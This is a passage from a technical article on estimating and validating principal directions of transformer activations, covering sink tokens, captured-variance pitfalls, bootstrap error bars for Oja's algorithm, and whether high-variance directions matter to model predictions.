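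Estimates from two halves of a corpus can match even when the directions are specific to that corpus. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, ran a similar check on the mean activation of Microsoft's small model Phi-2, taken after the normalisation step and excluding the first 16 positions. The means from two halves of the documents had a cosine between 0.94 and 0.99, but the means for prose and code had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84. Estimating the principal directions from a third sample, drawn from a different kind of text, would show whether they also depend on the kind of text.

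Captured variance is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose a method returns 64 directions for Llama 3.1 8B, one of them the sink direction and the other 63 random. With sinks included, these directions capture 96.9% of the variance, close to the 97.6% or so that the best 64 would capture if the remaining variance followed the curve above. With sinks excluded, the 63 random directions capture 1.5%, while the best 63 capture 23%.

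Delisle and Tan found the same problem in sparse autoencoders. If w is the top direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share is

w × (unexplained share along the top direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

One set of autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the top direction unexplained. Reporting the second figure too requires one extra projection.

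| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Angles to the exact directions | An algorithm that has not converged | Too little data; accurate but useless directions |
| Different starts and orders | Results that depend on chance or order | An error that every run repeats |
| Two halves of the corpus | Too little data | Directions specific to the corpus |
| Captured variance with sinks | Failure to find the sink direction | Almost any error in the content directions |
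| Captured variance without sinks | Missing content directions | Confusion between directions of similar variance |

Determining whether a convergence theorem applies to the data requires two measurements beyond these checks: how long activations stay correlated and how large their norms get.

For 80 joined layers, the exact covariance matrix C is too large to store. A second pass over the data can still compute Cv̂ for an estimated direction v̂ and compare it with λ̂v̂, where λ̂ is the variance along v̂. The length of Cv̂ − λ̂v̂, divided by the distance from λ̂ to the nearest other eigenvalue, is an upper bound on the sine of the angle between v̂ and a true eigenvector. But a small difference shows only that v̂ is close to some eigenvector, which may not be one of the top k. EigenGame's ResNet-200 test had a similar weakness.

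### Error bars in one pass

Xu and Li estimate the error of Oja's algorithm without an exact reference or a second pass. Their method is a bootstrap, which uses random reweighting of the data to imitate the effect of drawing a new sample. *Bootstrapping the error of Oja's algorithm* (2021) had introduced a bootstrap for the top direction alone, and theirs covers k directions:

1. Run Oja's algorithm as usual, with a constant step size η.
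2. Run B further copies on the same stream. For each new activation x, every copy draws its own random weight w, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and adds ηw x(xᵀV̂) to its directions instead of ηx(xᵀV̂).
3. At the end, compute the sin-squared error between each copy and the ordinary estimate.

The distribution of these B values approximates the distribution of the ordinary estimate's error. With B = 200, about 95% of estimates should have an error below the 190th smallest value.

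The method works because the error of an accurate estimate is roughly Σ aᵢyᵢzᵢ, where yᵢ and zᵢ are the coordinates of activation i along a top and a tail direction, and aᵢ is smaller for older activations. The difference between a copy and the ordinary estimate is roughly Σ aᵢ(wᵢ − 1)yᵢzᵢ. Since wᵢ − 1 has mean zero and variance one, the two sums have the same variance when the activations are independent.

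Xu and Li tested the method on simulated normal data with 100 dimensions, 2,000 samples and k = 3. They built 95% confidence regions for the entries of the estimated directions. When the tail eigenvalues fell steeply, with an exponent of 4, the regions contained the true values 94.8% of the time. This dropped to 93.0% with an exponent of 1 and to 91.4% with 0.5. The curve for Llama 3.1 8B has an exponent of 0.7, so its error bars would probably be slightly too narrow even if the model's activations were independent and normal.

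Correlation between tokens is a much larger problem. Because each token gets its own weight, the bootstrap sum leaves out the covariance between tokens. If that covariance raises the true error variance by a factor of 11.2, the error bars on the angle are too narrow by a factor of about 3.3. Giving all the tokens in a document the same weight would include this covariance, if the steps are small enough that the estimate barely moves within a document. The theorem does not cover this change, and Xu and Li list data from Markov chains as future work.

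Sink tokens fit the theorem's sub-Gaussian assumption poorly. The assumption concerns the tails after every direction is rescaled to unit variance. If one token in 1,024 is a sink, its rescaled coordinate along its own direction is about 32. The sub-Gaussian norm, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is about 12 for this coordinate and 1.6 for a normally distributed one. The theorem's guarantee assumes the norm is a modest constant, so it weakens as the norm grows.

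The bootstrap also measures only random error. If the steps are too small for the estimate to reach the right subspace, the copies will be close to the ordinary estimate and equally wrong. Storing 200 copies of 64 directions at width 4,096 takes 210 MB, three times as much as the exact covariance matrix. The method is more useful for a few directions of a very wide vector, such as the joined layers.

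### Do high-variance directions matter to the model?

Keeping only the high-variance directions can badly damage a model. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's residual stream at blocks 3 to 8 onto its top principal directions.

| Directions kept | Variance captured | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
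| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

The captured variance probably includes the sink direction, so 99.9% of the total may leave out much of the variation among ordinary tokens. But Wang and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1 8B supports the same conclusion, and they excluded the longest activations from the decomposition. They replaced the residual stream with zeros and then restored its components, starting with the largest. They needed 96.9% of the directions to recover 99% of the lost performance, compared with 39.1% for attention outputs.

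Both experiments show that the low-variance directions matter as a group, but not that a single low-variance direction matters more than a single high-variance one. Salfati makes that claim from a test on Mistral 7B, which compared the top 128 principal directions at block 15 with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 3% if overlap means the average squared cosine, so the sets seem almost unrelated. But the calibration set had only 8,192 tokens for vectors of width 4,096, so noise alone could make the predictive directions look random.

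Another of Salfati's results supports the opposite conclusion. Small random changes had about the same effect on GPT-2's predictions along each principal direction. Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity and concludes that it is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance by this definition is exactly as concentrated as variance.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) also finds a positive relationship. It measured how much the MLPs of Qwen3-8B amplify or shrink a small change along each of about 1,000 directions per block, including 512 principal directions. Amplification rose with variance. At block 22, the MLP shrank changes along principal directions only slightly, with a gain of about −0.03, compared with −0.12 for random directions. These gains measure the response of one module, not the effect on the model's final predictions. In fine-tuning, Paischer and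 colleagues got worse results when they started from the lowest-variance directions than when they started from the highest-variance ones.

Variance can also miss a direction that the model relies on. In Phi-2, Tuomi removed each activation's component along the mean direction, which centring discards before PCA. This changed the next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 1.43 at layer 6, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.27 at layer 14. Removing the same amount along a random direction changed them by 0.020 to 0.025.

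The same comparison would work for an estimated principal direction. One could remove the direction at one layer and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along a random direction. A large effect would not show that the direction is informative about the text. Llama 2 7B, for example, depends on its massive activations, although they are nearly constant across inputs.
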